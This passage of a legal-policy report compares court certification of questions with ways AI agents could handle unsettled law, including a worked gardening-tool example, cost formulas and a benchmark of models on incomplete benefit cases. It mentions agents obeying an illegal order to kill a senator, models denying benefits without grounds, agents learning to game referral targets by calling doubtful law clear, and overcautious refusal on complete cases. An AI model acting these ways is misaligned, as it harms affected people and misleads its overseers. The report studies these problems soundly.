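| Section 1254(2) questions to the US Supreme Court | No | No | None in the statute | The asking court, and other US courts as precedent |

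Certification stays small and fairly quick because one court can choose whether to ask and the other can choose whether to answer. The federal appeals courts certify about 32 cases a year, and answers take roughly six to nine months.

The duty to refer seems to explain only the smaller part of why Europe has so many more questions. The CJEU's tables show that about 65 per cent of the 14,699 references since 1961 came from courts outside the named constitutional, supreme and specialist courts, and most of those courts could choose whether to refer. The division is rough, because a lower court may be the last resort in a small case, and a lower judge may ask early because a higher court would have to ask later. Still, most references came from judges who were free to decide for themselves and could count on an answer. The three exceptions to the duty limit how many references it adds, but courts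 of last resort that rely on them have to explain why they didn't refer.

National courts sent 129 references in 1982, when the EU's predecessor had ten members, and five times as many in 2025. Binding answers should reduce the number over time, since a court need not refer a point that the CJEU has decided, but new legislation and new member states have more than offset this effect.

European references are slow largely because of a backlog. At the 2025 rate, the 772 pending references would take about sixteen and a half months to clear, close to the average time a reference takes. *CILFIT* took eleven months in 1981–82, while *Remling* took twenty-seven. The court also spends time on translation and on hearing from governments across the EU, since each answer will bind their courts. Four governments and the European Commission gave their views in *Remling*.

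Section 1254(2) causes almost no delay because appeals courts almost never use it. Asking and answering are both optional, as they are when a federal court certifies a question to a state high court, so discretion alone does not explain why it is so rarely used. Unlike a state high court, the Supreme Court can wait for the losing party to petition for review.

None of the three procedures combines a duty to ask with a freedom to refuse. If Congress made federal courts certify every doubtful question of state law, parties in Ohio would have to wait in every such case, and the state supreme court would often refuse to answer. Breland instead proposes that state courts have a duty to answer. Most European references come from judges who do not have to ask but can count on an answer, so under her rule state courts would probably receive more questions as well as refuse fewer.

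## Proposals for AI agents that meet unclear law: judge, predict or ask

Businesses, like courts, have to act on unsettled law. While the Minnesota Supreme Court considers the battery case, every marketplace that stores and ships other companies' goods in the state has to decide whether to change its practices. In some businesses, part of that decision may now be made by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as listing goods or answering customers with little supervision.

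### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the main proposal for keeping such agents within the law in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025). A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means while otherwise serving its principal, the person or organization it works for. They want the law to require this design at least where the stakes are highest, as in government. In one of their invented cases, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill a senator, and the agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might refuse such an order out of conscience or fear of prison, but neither would stop software built only to obey.

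O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, as many earlier writers assumed they would have to. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot count as agents under the common law, so the duties of a human agent do not bind them now. O'Keefe and colleagues would change the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them all the rights of a person.

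An order to kill a senator is clearly illegal, but an agent also needs a method for cases where the law is unclear. How to handle those cases is the fourth of ten research questions at the end of their article.

### Judging for itself

The agent could rely on its own reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues see two problems with this. The agent's reading might be radically unorthodox, and a willingness to act on such readings could threaten the stability of the legal order. The law may also have no determinate answer in some cases. They also want some way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or only rationalizing.

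*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods of aligning AI systems with written rules have no mechanism for dealing with ambiguity. It proposes two. The first uses prompts (instructions to a model) based on the canons that judges use to interpret statutes, which limit the model's freedom when it applies a rule. The second rewrites ambiguous rules so that models apply them more consistently, much as a government agency refines its regulations. The paper reports initial promise for both.

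The rewriting process suits rules that an AI company writes for its own models, because the company can change them. A shop's agent cannot rewrite a state's product law, so the canons are more useful in that case, but a consistent reading can still be wrong. The judges in the Whitmires' insurance case could not agree on how North Carolina's courts read statutes. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) raises the same choice for agents, between following a statute's text and following its purpose. A developer who builds one approach into a model makes that choice for everyone who uses the model.

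### Predicting what a court would hold

A second option, which O'Keefe and colleagues find more intuitively appealing, is for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would rule. This ties its decisions to the human authority that people already accept to resolve legal disputes.

They limit what the prediction may take into account. The agent must not assume that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to grant a pardon, because any of these might change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. They compare the agent with a federal court making an Erie guess, which could not properly base its guess on a belief that the deciding justice on the state's highest court takes bribes.

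Their examples are mostly wrongful ways of winning. A seller's agent would also need to exclude at least the chance that nobody sues. Most buyers of a cheap product won't go to court, so an agent that counted on this would treat many illegal sales as safe. The agent should predict how a court would rule if a buyer did sue.

Predicting unsettled law is riskier for an AI agent than for a federal court. A federal judge has no stake in the result and hears from both sides, while an agent works for one side and usually hears no opposing argument. An agent also has less need to predict, because it can often choose not to take the doubtful action, while a judge normally has to decide the case.

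O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that there is sometimes no court ruling to predict, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. Even when prediction is possible, it gives only a probability, so someone has to decide how much risk of illegality is acceptable. They think some risk can be acceptable, at least for some laws.

### Asking as the third option

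Their article treats asking mainly as inefficient. They think an agent should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, but that doing so on every legal question would "dramatically decrease its efficiency". They expect that by the time very capable agents are common, AI systems will be able to give those agents good legal advice as fast as they work.

The objection is to asking every time. Federal appeals courts certify questions in only a tiny share of their cases, so a procedure for asking need not slow down ordinary work. Better legal advice solves only part of the problem, because on unsettled law a lawyer, human or AI, can only offer another prediction. It may be better than the agent's own, but it isn't an answer from someone with the authority to settle the question.

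*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that under agency law, a human agent can become obligated to seek clarification from the principal, and suggests that designers of AI systems could borrow agency law's structure. A principal such as a shop owner can decide whether to risk selling a legally doubtful product, but has no more power than the agent to settle what a state's statute means.

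Lawfare describes another idea, "algorithmic resignation", in which an organization limits its use of an algorithm in favour of human decisions, depending on factors such as uncertainty and the user's expertise. This is closer to abstention than to certification, because the decision itself moves to someone else.

The term comes up in a discussion of discrimination, where the example is a model that has learned to associate men with violent crime and refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. Asking carries the same risk, because if an agent found more legal doubts in the requests of one group of customers, those customers would wait longer.

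*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which agents would seldom need to ask. It argues that a legal system can govern AI agents in practice only if the legal answers they need are available to a machine when they act. For example, an agent's software would check a record of the limits of the agent's authority as it runs. This would help with questions such as whether the agent may sign a contract, but it could not supply an answer that no court or legislature has given.

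No published work appears to name certification as the model for an AI agent that meets unclear law. O'Keefe and colleagues come close when they discuss the Erie guess, but they do not go on to discuss certification, which federal courts use to avoid guessing. The mapping that follows is original to this report.

### A selling agent and a doubtful listing

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a busy owner who lets software advertise a new product and handle the sales, until it sells the product for half its value. That mistake concerns the owner's own interests, but the software could also face a question of state law. In a hypothetical example, a statute forbids online sales of a "locking knife" unless the carrier checks the buyer's age on delivery. The agent is about to list a gardening tool for buyers in that state. The tool has several attachments, one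 of which is a short pruning blade that locks open, and the shop's carrier does not check ages.

The agent first has to work out whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possible tests, including where the AI system operates, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Here the statute covers any sale to a buyer in the state, so the choice is easy. The agent then looks for court decisions and finds only one, in which the state's intermediate appeals court applied the statute to a folding hunting knife. Courts in other states with similar statutes disagree about tools.

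Those sources leave the law unsettled, and the agent needs a test that will lead it to that conclusion. The European test from *CILFIT* would suit the agent better than Rehnquist's, because under *CILFIT* the agent could not rely on its own confidence alone.

The agent next checks whether the answer would affect what it should do, much as a certified question must be determinative. If the marketplace bans all blades, the statute makes no difference and the agent should not ask about it. It also should not ask if the shop can switch cheaply to a carrier that checks ages, because the shop can then comply with the statute on either reading. This check would probably make it unnecessary to ask about many legal doubts in commerce.

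If the doubt remains, the agent has to frame a neutral question, such as whether the statute covers a hand tool, sold for gardening, with a blade that locks open. "May we sell our gardening tool, which is not a knife?" assumes the answer. The agent should send the facts with the question, including any that hurt the shop, such as an old advertisement that called the tool a knife. The question in Mainspring's case needed rewording even though it came from a neutral court. The agent's question comes from one side, so the agent should also have to give the best argument for each reading.

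The agent should send the question first to the owner, who may prefer to drop the product, and then to whoever can give an authoritative answer. Finding such an authority is harder than any of the earlier steps. While it waits, the agent holds back the listing in that one state and keeps selling elsewhere.

The Ninth Circuit said in advance what it would do if the Arizona Supreme Court declined to answer, and an agent needs a similar default for when its question goes unanswered. For a gardening tool, the obvious default is to leave the listing out. Doing nothing is less safe for an agent that handles repeat orders of medicine, because holding an order could harm a patient.

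When an answer arrives, the agent applies it to the listing and records the question, the facts and the date. If the answer is that the statute doesn't cover gardening tools, the agent can list similar ones without asking again. But it should not apply the answer in another state or to a hunting knife sold with a trowel. If the answer is a general definition, as Arizona's was, the agent still has to apply it to the tool, and some doubt may remain.

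### When the answer is worth the wait

The decision rule for judges in an earlier section compared asking with predicting. The agent can also leave the product out. Let *p* be the chance that the listing is illegal, *V* the profit if it is legal, *L* the loss if it is illegal, and *d* the cost of asking, including sales lost during the wait. Assume that asking always gets an answer.

Listing the tool at once is worth (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L* on average. Leaving it out is worth nothing. Asking is worth (1 − *p*) × *V* − *d*, because the agent lists the tool only if the answer allows it. Asking therefore beats listing if *p* × *L* is greater than *d*, and beats leaving the tool out if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *d*. The agent should ask when both are true, which means when

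*d* / *L* < *p* < 1 − *d* / *V*.

Suppose the tool would earn $400 if the listing is legal and cost $2,000 if it is not.

| Cost of asking | Ask if the chance that the listing is illegal is |
|---|---|
| $50 | between 2.5% and 87.5% |
| $150 | between 7.5% and 62.5% |
| $300 | between 15% and 25% |
| $350 | at no level |

If getting an answer takes little time and money, the agent should ask about almost any real doubt. If the answer takes the six to nine months that state courts usually need, the lost sales could use up most of the profit on an ordinary product. When asking costs too much however great the doubt, the agent has to rely on its prediction and should list the tool only if the chance that it is illegal is below about 17 per cent. If one answer covers many listings, they share the cost of preparing the question, but each still loses sales during the wait.

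The calculation treats breaking the law as a loss to weigh against gains, which a law-following agent is not supposed to do. It is tolerable for a minor doubt about product rules if *L* includes the harm to buyers and the public as well as the shop's fine. It would be the wrong method when an action might be a serious crime, because not acting is nearly always better.

### Whether models notice that they should not decide

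None of this works unless the agent notices that there is doubt. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its training materials for officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. From these they wrote 250 questions, most of them about whether a claimant was eligible. In 56 per cent of the questions they deliberately left out one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the right response was to say that the case was inconclusive.

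Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's document tool NotebookLM were all given the same statutes and official guidance, and they got 84 to 90 per cent of the complete cases right. On the inconclusive cases they averaged 15 per cent, with Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM at 8 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits outright in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none contained a fact that disqualified the claimant.

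The 15 per cent probably makes the systems look worse than they are. The basic prompt told them to give a "clear determination", without saying that they could decline. With detailed instructions to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing, the systems scored much higher on inconclusive cases, but GPT 5.2 became too cautious on the complete ones.

| System | Inconclusive cases, basic prompt | Inconclusive cases, detailed instructions | Complete cases, basic prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions |
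|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 44% | 84% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 15% | 65% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT 5.2 | 30% | 90% | 85% | 68% |

The researchers' method, called SPEC, scored 89 per cent on both kinds of case. It splits the work among three instances of a model. One lists everything the law requires, another checks each requirement against the facts, and the last reviews the result and can overturn it. When the researchers merged the checking and reviewing stages, accuracy on the inconclusive cases fell to 70 per cent. This is consistent with the idea that a model's first impression is a poor guide to whether it has enough information. The same team designed the method and wrote the questions, so the result needs independent testing.

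Even 89 per cent accuracy could produce many needless questions, because real doubts are much rarer in ordinary work than in this test. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 legal questions were doubtful, then at SPEC's rates it would flag about 45 of them and mishandle about 105 of the 950 clear ones. If all 105 mistakes were needless referrals, 70 per cent of the agent's referrals would be unnecessary. Some would instead be wrong decisions, which are worse for the customer. An agent in ordinary use would therefore need to be much more accurate on clear questions than on doubtful ones.

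The test also measures how agents handle missing facts, not unsettled law. Afane and colleagues describe He and colleagues' work on ambiguous rules as a separate, complementary problem. An agent can notice that a fact is missing by comparing the case with a list of requirements, but when the law is unsettled, the list itself is in doubt. The agent should look for a missing fact itself or ask the people involved, whereas only someone with authority can settle the law. Missing facts still matter to a procedure for asking about unsettled law, because state courts refuse questions whose facts are incomplete.

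A model can also notice a gap and still ask the wrong question. Afane and colleagues cite a test in which models that could solve a fully stated problem picked the right clarifying question only 40 to 50 per cent of the time when part of the problem was missing. In another test, on medical diagnosis, models told to ask questions performed 11 per cent worse than when they diagnosed at once.

An agent must also know which court has the final say. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial legal research tools made mistakes about this. One reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Another relied on a Missouri statute that the state's supreme court had struck down in the very case the tool cited. Those tools are now more than two years old, and newer ones may do better.

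*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging a model's answer by whether legal authority supports it, which is closer to what an agent needs. One sample question concerns a missed deadline for a bankruptcy appeal. The paper's ideal answer gives the rule that sets the deadline, then adds that whether a late filing deprives the court of jurisdiction depends on the governing statute and the circuit's decisions. A model that flatly refuses to discuss the law loses marks. The examples illustrate good and bad answers and do not measure how often current models meet the standard.

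Researchers could use certified questions to test directly whether a model can tell unsettled law from settled law. An order such as the Ninth Circuit's in Mainspring's case shows that federal judges found a point of state law open on a particular date. Researchers could give a model a mix of certified questions and questions that state courts had already settled, along with the law as it stood at the time, and count how often it tells them apart. The state court's later answer would also show whether the model's prediction was right. That answer would have to come after the model's training, since the model might otherwise have read it. The sample would be small, and judges sometimes certify a question as much for its importance as for their doubt about the answer.

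## What an AI agent would need from the authority it asks

The agent in the gardening-tool example can send its question to the shop's owner in seconds, but American law makes it difficult for the owner to find someone with the power to answer it. A certified question comes from a court that already has a dispute before it. Nobody has sued the shop, which only wants to know whether a listing would be legal.

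### The federal bar on advisory opinions

Federal courts do not give advisory opinions. In 1793 President Washington's government asked the Supreme Court for help with questions of international law. In its letter, which appears in The Founders' Constitution's *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 1*, the government first asked whether the justices could properly give such advice. If they could, they were free to strike out any question they felt unable to answer. The justices declined in a four-sentence letter. FindLaw's *What Are Advisory Opinions?* gives the modern explanation, which is that Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to cases and controversies.

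The refusal was not uniquely American. *Advisory Opinions and the Problem of Legal Authority* (Burset, 2021) describes how English judges, who had routinely advised the Crown, turned against the practice in the decades before 1793, as did judges in British-ruled Bengal. Burset traces the change to growing disagreement among lawyers about how much weight a precedent carried. Judges feared that readers would give informal advice more authority than it deserved.

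Burset leaves certified questions out of his definition of an advisory opinion. English judges went on advising other courts after they stopped advising the Crown, and the US Supreme Court's power to answer lower courts' questions has apparently never raised a constitutional concern. An AI agent can't use that exception because it is not a court. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that AI agents also lack legal personhood and standing (the right to sue), so the agent can't bring its own case and the shop would have to ask.

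### Routes that are open now

A declaratory judgment is the closest a federal court comes to giving advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Creation of remedy*, a court may declare the rights of any interested party, with the force of a final judgment. But the statute requires an "actual controversy" and excludes most federal tax disputes. The Department of Justice's *Declaratory Actions*, part of an archived manual, adds that the procedure can't be used for hypothetical or academic problems. The shop would probably qualify if a state official had threatened to prosecute it over the tool, but not if nobody had noticed the listing. The case would take as long as any other lawsuit, including appeals. A state court would be the better place to sue, because a federal judge could only predict what the state's statute means or certify the question.

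Some agencies answer questions before any dispute arises. A person or company unsure whether a product or action would break federal securities law can ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a no-action letter. If the staff grant the request, they say they would not recommend enforcement action against the requester based on the facts it described, according to the SEC's *No Action Letters*. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, says getting a no-action letter typically takes several months.

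A no-action letter does not settle what the law means. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, said that all staff statements are nonbinding and create no enforceable rights, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The SEC withdrew some earlier letters in 2018. A requester gets reassurance about how the regulator is likely to act, which may be enough if the regulator is its main worry.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, gives firmer answers. A taxpayer can request a letter ruling. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025) describes this as a written determination about the taxpayer's status or the tax effects of its acts. The taxpayer must ask before filing the relevant return, and an answer usually takes months. The standard fee in 2026 is $43,700, with reduced fees of $3,450 and $9,775 for certain small organizations, according to the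 accounting firm RSM.

The IRS can revoke a ruling that it decides was wrong. Ezel's *IRS revokes a 2019 investment-tax-credit ruling, but only going forward*, a website's summary of one such decision, explains that the revocation was not retroactive, so the taxpayer kept the benefit of the ruling for the earlier period. Other taxpayers can't cite a letter ruling as precedent, even if their facts are identical.

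The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) can give legal answers that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the president holds this power and usually delegates it to the attorney general, who delegates it to the OLC. The president and federal agencies can ask the OLC for an answer, but a shop can't. How long the OLC takes depends on the question.

Law & Liberty's *Debating Advisory Capacity for Courts* reports that high courts in nineteen states have given advisory opinions at some time, and that ten or eleven still do. The count depends on how one treats North Carolina, the state with no certification procedure. Governors may request opinions in all the states that still give them, and legislatures may in all but Florida and South Dakota, as Law & Liberty notes elsewhere. A 2002 study found that even the busiest state, Alabama, averaged only about five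 opinions a year.

These opinions can arrive quickly. In March 2026 the Massachusetts Senate sent the justices of the state's Supreme Judicial Court five questions about a voters' petition to open most records of the legislature and governor to the public. Their *Opinion of the Justices to the Senate* (2026) came 45 days later, nine days before the deadline for a vote. The justices answered the two questions about whether the petition was properly before the legislature. They declined the three about whether the measure would violate the state constitution, because those were "not amenable to consideration in the abstract".

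In 2023, Maine's justices took only 29 days to invite briefs, hear argument and answer their legislature's questions about four measures that voters had proposed. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Opinion of the Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court* (2023) explains that the asker must need guidance for its own action on a matter of immediate concern, and that the opinion is advice from the individual justices and does not bind anyone in future cases. In 1996, the justices had warned about the drawbacks of answering quickly. They prepared that year's answer, printed in the Maine Legislature's *Legislative Record* (1996), on a tight schedule without full facts, oral argument or full briefing.

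| Route | Who may ask | How long it takes | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal declaratory judgment | An interested party in an actual controversy | As long as a lawsuit and its appeals | The parties |
| SEC no-action letter | Any person or company unsure about securities law | Typically several months | Nobody, though the staff state their position towards the requester |
| IRS letter ruling | A taxpayer, before filing the return | Usually months | The IRS, towards that taxpayer, unless it revokes the ruling |
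| OLC opinion | The president and federal agencies | Varies | The executive branch |
| State justices' advisory opinion | Governors and most legislatures, in ten or eleven states | 29 and 45 days in the Maine and Massachusetts examples | Nobody |

None of these routes would give the shop a binding answer about the knife statute before a dispute arose, which is a serious objection to using certification as a model for private agents. The best reply is that certification did not exist either until the Florida legislature created it. A state could let its consumer regulator rule on such questions, protect sellers who rely on a ruling, and allow anyone affected to appeal to the state's courts. If the regulator were wrong about what the state's highest court would hold, buyers would bear the harm from sales made in the meantime, so this protection suits products like pruning blades better than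 medicines.

### Permission, advice and authority

People inside the business will answer more quickly than any of these bodies, so the agent needs to record whether an answer is the owner's permission, a lawyer's prediction or an authoritative ruling. Without that record, an agent could easily make the mistake that Burset's judges feared. If it stores a lawyer's cautious opinion as "listing approved", another copy of the agent might read the note a year later, treat the law as settled, and list a different tool in a different state. A better record would name the person who answered, the facts and state concerned, and whether the answer binds anyone.

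The OLC is a harder case because it has real authority but works for the same government as the agents that might ask it. Its opinions could settle many routine doubts, including some about rules that would never reach a court. But if the doubt is about the president's own order, an opinion from the president's lawyers is a weak safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring AI agents to refuse some presidential interpretations would intrude on the president's authority, but leave the question open.

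Certification avoids this conflict because the answering court is independent of both parties. A rule for government agents could preserve some of that independence by treating the OLC's answer as enough for ordinary administration but not for an order to use force against a political opponent. If the constitutional objection defeated this rule, agents would be bound by the answers of an office inside the branch they are meant to keep within the law.

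### Thousands of copies and one question

The CJEU's backlog suggests that no court could answer every legal question AI agents might raise. But copies of one agent will often have the same question, so one authoritative answer could serve them all.

The decision rule for judges, set out earlier, needs only a small change to cover this case. Let *N* be the number of copies facing the question and *F* the fixed cost of preparing and submitting it. Let *l* be the loss for each copy if the prediction is wrong, and *w1* and *w0* each copy's loss from waiting if the authority answers or refuses. As before, *e* is the chance that the prediction is wrong and *r* the chance of refusal. Asking is better than acting on the prediction if

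(1 − *r*) × *e* × *l* > *F* / *N* + (1 − *r*) × *w1* + *r* × *w0*.

Suppose a wrong prediction costs $100 per copy, including harm to customers. Waiting costs $5 per copy if the authority answers and $2.50 if it refuses, which has a probability of 0.2. Preparing the question costs $40,000, a little less than the IRS's standard fee. These figures are illustrative.

| Copies facing the question | Fixed cost per copy | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
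|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | never |
| 1,000 | $40 | 56% |
| 10,000 | $4 | 11% |
| 100,000 | $0.40 | 6% |

With a thousand copies, asking is still not worthwhile on a yes-or-no question, because an agent that picks the likelier answer should be wrong no more than half the time. With ten thousand, asking is worthwhile when the agent has moderate doubts. However many copies there are, the chance of error must be above about 5.6 per cent for asking to be worthwhile, because every copy loses something by waiting. Once an agent is in wide use, the size of the fee hardly matters, and shortening the wait helps much more than lowering the fee.

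Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kolt expects most agents to run on a few underlying models, which could make apparently different agents behave in highly correlated ways. He calls this risk a "legal monoculture". He is mainly concerned with agents that write and interpret law, but the same problem affects agents that try to obey it. If ten thousand shops consulted different lawyers, some of the lawyers would probably disagree about the knife statute, which would show that its meaning is in doubt. Ten thousand copies of one model may all give the same reading, and their agreement would be almost no evidence that the reading is right.

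Someone therefore has to merge the copies' questions before they reach the authority. The agent's developer could do this and have a lawyer discard the many needless questions that a cautious agent is likely to raise. The answer then has to reach every copy. The SEC does part of this, because requests for staff advice and the replies normally become public under federal regulations (eCFR). The IRS's letter rulings are a poor model, because IRS staff do not rely on them as precedent in other cases. The agency's published revenue rulings are a better one, because the IRS says they may serve as precedents.

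Automating the authority would help it handle more questions, but it could bring the monoculture back. Kolt notes that some federal judges already use AI systems to research cases and draft opinions. If an authority drafted its answers with the same model the agents use, those answers might repeat the agents' mistake and give it official force. The reviewers would need to reach their own view before seeing the model's draft.

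### One ruling that steers every agent

A single answer is efficient because it applies to every agent at once, which is also its main danger. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one district judge who could change how every law-following agent reads the law. Even an honest judge may have an unusual legal philosophy, and a ruling with immediate effect on every agent would amplify it. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect pressure on the courts to grow as agents take higher-stakes actions.

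They suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents. They cite the three-judge panels that hear certain election cases as precedent, though they do not specify the size of their own panel. Random selection would stop parties from choosing a sympathetic judge. A panel would also make rare views less likely to prevail. If one judge in ten holds an eccentric reading, it would prevail 10 per cent of the time before a single random judge, but only 2.8 per cent of the time before a panel of three. A panel helps much less when judges are closely divided, since a view held by 40 per cent of them would still win about 35 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the judges do not persuade one another.

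A federal panel also could not settle state law. Its ruling on the knife statute would be another Erie guess, with far wider effects than an ordinary one, so the argument for certifying the question to the state's highest court is unusually strong.

The best reply to the worry about concentrated power is that power is already concentrated without any ruling. If nobody gives an authoritative answer, the developer's choices in building the model will shape how every copy acts, and the developer need not publish reasons or hear an appeal. A court's ruling is easier to see and challenge, which is a reason for agents to ask a court, though not a single judge.

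Panels also do not address the risk that obedient agents will slow the law's development. O'Keefe and colleagues think that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. If every agent obeys an early answer at once, new cases that might show its faults will become rarer. This strengthens Long's complaint that certification settles the law too soon. Lawfare's workshop proceedings add that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended.

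Two limits would reduce these drawbacks. An answer could lapse after a few years unless the authority renewed it, and people could still be allowed to act on a different reading themselves and defend it in court. The gardening shop's owner could then list the tool by hand and accept the risk of prosecution. Some test cases would still reach the courts, though fewer than if agents also acted on different readings.

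### What to do during the wait

A certifying court can pause its case, but an agent may be in the middle of a task that can't wait. An agent can safely hold off on a doubtful sale, but not on some other tasks, such as repeat orders of medicine. Lawfare's proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers who depend on it.

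When inaction could hurt someone or break the law, the agent should hand the decision to a responsible person at once and say what will happen if nobody acts. The person may not understand the law any better than the agent does, but can judge the emergency and take responsibility for the choice. The agent should still send the legal question to the authority, because the answer will help in the next case.

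Sometimes the agent can take a reversible step, much as a taxpayer can pay under protest, meeting a demand without conceding that it is lawful. According to a historical note to the declaratory judgment statute, federal courts ordinarily leave state tax disputes alone if the taxpayer can pay this way and recover the money through the state's courts. An agent that keeps a landlord's accounts could likewise pay a doubtful local charge, record the objection and claim a refund if the answer is favourable.

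A step is reversible only if everyone affected can recover what they lost. If an agent sends a customer's medical records to a doubtful recipient, it can't make the recipient forget them. A refund months later may not help someone who needed the money for rent. Before it acts, the agent should check who bears the loss during the wait and whether that person has agreed to it. It should also consider the stakes, because being reversible doesn't make a serious crime legal.

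### If no answer comes

State high courts sometimes take years to refuse a certified question, so an agent needs a deadline from the start. Wyoming treats a request as refused after thirty days, a rule that would suit agents well. The agent should also state what it will do at the deadline, so that the owner can object in advance. Urgent questions would need a faster track, as in Europe, with a test strict enough to exclude most questions.

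An authority can save time by announcing in advance which questions it will refuse. Each year, the IRS publishes a list of issues on which it will not give letter rulings. An agent could check such a list before preparing a question and, if the issue is on it, go straight to its default.

The agent must not treat silence or refusal as permission, because an authority may decline to answer for reasons unrelated to which side is right, as the Tennessee punitive damages case showed. The shop then has to decide for itself. The owner could reasonably decide to sell the gardening tool based on a well-supported prediction that the sale is legal. But if the act might be a grave crime, the owner's willingness to take the risk should make no difference.

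### Slanted questions, stalling and avoiding doubt

Existing procedures penalize an asker who slants the question. The SEC staff's assurance depends on the facts in the request, so a shop that leaves out an awkward fact gets an assurance that doesn't cover its conduct. A taxpayer who omits a material fact, even accidentally, can lose the ruling and the fee, according to JD Supra's *IRS Letter-Procedure Update for 2026*.

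These penalties work only if someone discovers the omission. A stronger safeguard is to let an opponent respond, as Maine's justices did in 2023 when they invited briefs from any interested party. For the gardening tool, the state's attorney general or a consumer group could reply to the shop's account. Waiting for replies would delay the answer, so a short notice period may be enough for minor questions.

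Stalling is a different abuse, because the asker benefits from the wait whatever the answer is. A company might tell its agent to raise a legal doubt each time a customer demands a refund. To prevent this, asking should not suspend a duty to someone else unless the authority says so. The agent should pay the undisputed part at once, and could put the rest in a separate account, with interest for the customer if the company loses. The company would then gain little from delay but could still get an answer to a genuine doubt.

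Avoiding doubt is harder to detect because the agent never asks a question. If a developer penalizes an agent for every interruption, training may teach it to classify unsettled law as clear. Kolt describes a recurring tendency of AI agents to exploit the measures used to judge them, so a target such as "fewer than five referrals a week" would encourage this misclassification. Rewarding the agent for asking would instead flood the authority with questions.

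To discourage judges from treating doubtful law as settled, the CJEU requires courts of last resort to explain why they did not refer a question. An agent could likewise record a short reason whenever it treats a disputed point of law as settled, including the authority it relied on and the strongest source against it. Independent reviewers could then check a random sample of these records. If the agent had missed a real doubt in 2 per cent of its recorded decisions, a sample of 200 would include at least one such case about 98 per cent of the time, though the reviewers would still have to recognize the doubt. They would also need to sample the agent's ordinary work to find legal questions it never identified as legal.
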